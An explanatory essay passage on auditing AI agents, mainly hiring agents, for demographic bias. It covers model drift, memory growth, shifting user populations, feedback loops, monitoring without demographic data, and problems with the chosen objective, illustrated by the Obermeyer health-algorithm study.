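An audit result describes the agent on the day of the test, and the model may change soon afterwards. An employer that asks a provider for "the latest version" can receive a new model without changing its own software. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The test did not involve demographics, but it shows how much behaviour can change under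 one product name. An employer can often choose a fixed version until the provider retires it.

The deployer changes the agent too. A recruiter will add details about the employer on the first day, and such details widened the racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. A firm may also connect its hiring agent to a service that looks up candidates' social media accounts, which would give the agent photographs and information about friends and hobbies that were not in the test.

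An agent's behaviour changes as its memory builds up, even when nobody edits the agent. Testers usually start each run with an empty memory, while a hiring agent that has worked for six months has notes on hundreds of candidates and on what the recruiter liked. In the contact-centre study, notes from earlier coaching sessions changed more answers than the workers' names did. To account for this, a deployer could regularly copy the working agent's memory and run the matched sets from the copy.

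The people a system is used on may also differ from those it was tested on. In the triage study, Gemini showed bias against women over 65 but not against those under 45. A hospital near a university, with mostly young patients, could test that system on its own records, correctly find little bias against women, and recommend it to a hospital in a retirement town, where many more of the patients are women over 65.

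The EU Act will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Replacing the model might well qualify. Growth in the agent's memory or a change in who applies is much less likely to qualify, although either could affect the results as much as a new model would.

### When an agent shapes its own data

An agent that learns from results sees only the results of its own choices. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The neighbourhood they didn't visit can't gain a ball that day, even if crimes occur there.

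The same model fits a hiring agent that searches two job boards. Suppose its memory contains six good hires from board A and four from board B, and it chooses a board each time in proportion to those numbers. Let *p* be A's share of the remembered hires, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a candidate from each board turns out well. On each search,

chance of adding a hire from A = *p* × *a*

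chance of adding a hire from B = (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the boards are equally good, A's expected share of searches stays at 60% however long the agent works. More searching doesn't correct the imbalance, because the results keep reinforcing the lead A first gained by chance. If 50% of A's candidates and 45% of B's turn out well, the agent eventually sends nearly all its searches to A. If more women use board B than board A, the agent will gradually consider fewer women, even though B's candidates are almost as good.

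Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy. When the agent makes a good hire from A, it records the hire only with a probability equal to B's current share, and it records a good hire from B with a probability equal to A's. The chances of adding a record for A and for B become *p* × (1 − *p*) × *a* and *p* × (1 − *p*) × *b*, so the balance of new records depends only on *a* and *b*. In the example, the agent would settle at about 53% for A and 47% for B.

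This result is theoretical, and an employer might reasonably prefer the slightly better board. Many agents also don't update themselves so directly, but a note such as "strong candidates usually come from board A" can have much the same effect if the agent reads it before every search. A single test before release can't reveal the loop, because it takes many decisions to develop. An auditor could simulate a few months of work, or have the agent make some searches at random and compare the results with those of its usual searches.

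### Monitoring without demographic data

Because the agent and its users change, a deployer has to keep testing for bias. The deployer can track impact ratios in the live results for each job and each step. It can also rerun a sample of real cases with the demographic cue changed, without acting on the new results.

Live results accumulate slowly at most companies. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month would need nearly 16 months to collect the 1,570 people per group from the earlier sample-size example, and the model would probably have changed by then. Testing each month separately brings back the problem of false alarms, because a fair agent would have a 46% chance of failing at least one test in a year at the usual 5% threshold. A vendor with many customers can get results sooner by combining their data, but then it faces the pooling problem again.

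The main obstacle is that companies often don't know which groups people belong to. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information, and some may have collected it separately. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm because the missing data kept them from counting everyone or testing every position. That seems likely for the number of people affected, but the gaps between groups could be overestimated or underestimated if people who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

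An auditor can guess race from names and addresses, but mistakes distort the result. If two groups are the same size and she puts a random 20% of each in the wrong group, a real gap of 10 points will look like 6. If the agent is reacting to names, mistakes could instead make the gap between the inferred groups larger than the gap between the real ones. For example, the agent may treat a black applicant called Greg as it typically treats white applicants, and the auditor may also label him white because of his name.

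European law now gives companies somewhat more room to collect sensitive data, such as race or health. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Matched sets of invented CVs are synthetic data and can test for unequal treatment, so a company has a stronger case for using its applicants' real data if it is looking for unequal results.

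The US government is moving towards collecting less demographic data. Since 1966, large private employers have had to report the race and sex of their workforce each year. In July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Opponents replied that the agency would lose a tool for finding patterns of discrimination. Because the reports count employees and not rejected applicants, they cannot show what a hiring agent did, but they could help investigators decide which company's agent to examine.

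The problem is harder for everyday assistants. A travel company has little reason to ask customers their race, and many would object if it did. It could instead pay a panel of volunteers to state their background and use the agent normally, much as Seshadri and colleagues recruited speakers of two dialects.

### When the objective is the problem

Some critics object that auditors take a system's goal as given and check only whether the system applies it evenly. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

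The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Less money had been spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had more trouble getting care, so the algorithm treated them as healthier.

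Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the algorithm automatically selected. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share of black patients to 46.5%.

A matched-pair test that changed only race would have shown a flip rate of zero, because race wasn't an input. The system would also have passed a check of whether its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, as long as the auditor accepted cost as the right thing to predict. So the objection is correct about most tests in common use.

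Yet Obermeyer and colleagues were themselves conducting an audit. They found the problem by comparing the scores with illness, a measure closer to what the programme was for. They then worked with the manufacturer to revise the algorithm, without adding race, so that it predicted health as well as cost. The revision reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

An auditor can do the same for an agent if she has a second measure. The pymetrics models learned to find people who played games the way a firm's current employees did. An auditor would need data on job performance to check whether such people do the job better. A customer-service agent whose goal is to close cases quickly might give up sooner on people who need longer explanations, so its auditor should check whether customers got their refunds. Somebody has to decide what the system is for before the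 auditor can choose what to measure, and the company that built it may not be the right one to make that decision.
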